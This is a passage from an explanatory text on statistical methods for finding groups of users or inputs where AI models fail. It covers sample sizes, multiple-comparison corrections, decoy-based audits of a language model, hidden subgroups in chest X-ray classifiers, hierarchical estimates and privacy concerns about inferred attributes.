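The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 cases per group. Detecting the fall from 82% to 50% in the opening example takes only about 30, so severe failures can be found with far fewer cases than moderate ones.

Random sampling still requires a large sample to reach enough members of a small group. If the group makes up 5% of users, getting 290 members takes about 5,800 people. The comparison group would then be far larger than necessary, and using all of it lowers the requirement to about 170 members, or 3,400 people in total.

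Searching many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If 100 comparisons involve no real difference, about five will still be significant at the 5% level. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no attributes define 40 groups when taken one at a time and another 760 when taken in pairs. If there were no real differences, testing all 800 groups would produce about 40 false alarms.

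The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but with 100 comparisons, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 690 cases per group instead of 290.

False discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of any false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position r, that is no larger than

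q × r / number of comparisons

where q is the acceptable share. It then reports that finding and all those before it. With 100 comparisons and a q of 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.006, and none of the later ones meets its limit, the procedure reports the first three. Bonferroni at the 5% level would report only the first. For a search that leads to further investigation, tolerating a few false leads seems reasonable.

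### Discovery, decoys and confirmation

A group that stands out in a search probably does so partly by luck, so its gap will tend to shrink in new data. The usual safeguard is to search in one sample and test the resulting groups in another. For adherence, the two samples should contain different users, because results from the same user aren't independent.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) built an audit of language model failures around this idea. They start with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as whether the question is long. For each property, they compare the model's error rates on questions with and without it. They then randomly shuffle the yes and no labels to create decoys, which have no real connection to the errors. If 5 of 41 real properties and 1 of 100 decoys show a gap above some threshold, chance would account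 for about 0.41 of the real ones, or 8% of the five. The procedure uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimated share at or below 10%. A property must then show a gap of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on questions held back from the search.

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. They wrote one set themselves, and some of its questions required several lookups across linked tables. The procedure confirmed six patterns in this set, five of which reflected the same difficulty with long chains of lookups. The error rate was 65% on questions with long chains and 7.5% on the others. The other two sets were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The procedure confirmed no patterns in either, although SliceLine listed groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of up to 93%.

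A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows why the second sample matters. One property seemed to lower the error rate by 36 points in the discovery sample but by only 5 points in the second.

The decoys themselves had no clear advantage over standard methods. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every remaining pattern was false, and their procedure still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs with the LongBench v2 setup. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check did so in 1.4% of runs. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered their procedure's rate to 3.7%. With few decoys, all of them can too easily fall short of the largest real gap by chance, which makes the estimated share of false findings zero.

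The audit was also unlikely to detect moderate failures. In simulations with the same sample sizes, the procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a gap had to reach about 36 points in two of the setups and 46 in the third. The lack of findings on the public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors had no pattern. Larger samples would help, but a true gap of exactly ten points would still pass the ten-point requirement only about half the time, however large the second sample is.

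The study's properties describe questions with correct answers rather than users with preferences, so it doesn't test personalization. Its method could be applied to adherence scores, but the same judge scores both samples, so if it scores one group too harshly, the resulting gap would pass both stages.

### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for groups without a list of properties. They trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart, using images from a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. A mixture model then sorted images into 15 groups based on the first model's predictions and visual features from a general-purpose image model. They fitted the mixture model to one set of images and measured each group's results on another.

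Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and X-ray angle. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the discovered groups reveal gaps the usual analysis misses.

The worst group makes that comparison look stronger than it is. The model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in this group but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones, which means it diagnosed an enlarged heart in nearly every image. The group is essentially a collection of the model's positive diagnoses, about 61% of which were right. Because the mixture model had access to the predictions, it could form such a group without finding anything the patients had in common. A developer who sorted conversations partly by their adherence scores would likewise get a low-scoring group automatically.

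The second-worst group, with an accuracy of 76%, was more informative. It contained many images of patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on this group raised its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on enlarged hearts and its accuracy on normal hearts. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be partly due to chance.

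In a controlled test, the researchers added two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both misleading clues to the diagnosis. An analyst who knew about only one mark would have missed the much larger gaps that appeared when both were considered. The mixture model separated all four combinations without any information about either mark. The marks had a strong effect by design, so the test doesn't show that the method would find a subtle combination.

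The groups also depended on the visual features. Four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases when the features came from a medical image model, but none were with the general-purpose features. With both kinds of features, some groups had no clear explanation, even though the collection has unusually detailed records.

This study doesn't test personalization either. A similar study of adherence could group conversations by the content of users' messages, without using the scores, and then check each group's adherence with new users. The choice of features would matter there too, because features that mostly capture topic might separate legal questions from medical ones but miss users who dislike being reassured.

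### Small groups and hierarchical models

Searches often produce groups too small to measure well. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) judges models by their worst-group risk, the highest error rate in any group. This risk is worth measuring, but chance inflates the estimate. If a model's true adherence is 80% in each of 50 groups and the developer tests 100 cases per group, the lowest measured adherence will typically be about 71%.

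A hierarchical model reduces this problem by combining each group's own result with the average of all groups:

estimate = w × group's score + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups, and s is the standard error of the group's own score. A small group has a large s, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average. This makes the estimates more accurate overall.

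Pulling a group's score toward the overall average can also hide a real failure. Suppose the overall average is 80%, τ is 5 points, and one group's responses pass in 10 of 20 cases. The standard error is about 11 points, so w is one sixth and the estimate is 75%. If the group's true score is 50%, the estimate makes a serious failure look minor. With 500 cases and the same 50% score, the estimate would be 55%.

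The raw result in this example deserves attention because only about one in 390 groups with a true score of 80% would pass 10 or fewer of 20 cases. But in a search through 400 such groups, we would expect about one result like this by chance. The best response is to collect more cases from that group. Until then, publishing the raw score and the number of cases next to the adjusted estimate helps. An analyst can also use a model that allows for a few extreme groups and pulls them less strongly towards the average.

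### Inferred attributes and absent groups

Searching for failures by user attribute requires knowing those attributes, and the most relevant ones may be sensitive, such as religion or health. Many developers don't have this information. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review which found that less than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States reported on race or ethnicity, and less than 1% on socioeconomic factors.

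A developer could infer the missing attributes from people's conversations, but this creates records of things they may have chosen not to disclose. A wrong inference can harm the person it describes and, like an error in a value questionnaire, hide a gap between groups. Grouping people by their messages or results avoids explicit labels but doesn't remove the privacy problem. If everyone in a cluster asks about the same illness, membership reveals something about their health. Describing a cluster of five people in a published report could identify them.

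It seems better to ask volunteers for sensitive attributes, explain the purpose, and keep the answers separate from the assistant's memory, although volunteers may differ from other users. A developer can also limit how the attributes are used. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* considers a setting in which the attributes help to find groups during development, but the finished model may not be allowed to use them directly.

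No search can find a group that is missing from the data. If one user in a thousand belongs to a group, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 37% chance of containing none of its members. Public datasets can also be heavily skewed. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. Dividing such data more finely mostly makes the estimates less certain, as Jung and colleagues found when they sorted the prompts into 100 to 600 clusters, and it doesn't add the missing people.

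Tests with prepared prompts have the same limitation. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a program that proposes differences in behaviour between models and then checks them. According to the paper, the program's findings depend on the prompts, and it may miss rare failures.

People may also be missing from the data because the model served them badly. If users leave because an assistant ignores their preferences, the average score among those who remain will rise even though the model hasn't improved. Developers can detect this by reviewing complaints, interviewing former users, or comparing the people in the data with the people the product is meant for. They can then recruit members of the missing groups directly, which takes far fewer participants than a random sample large enough to include them.
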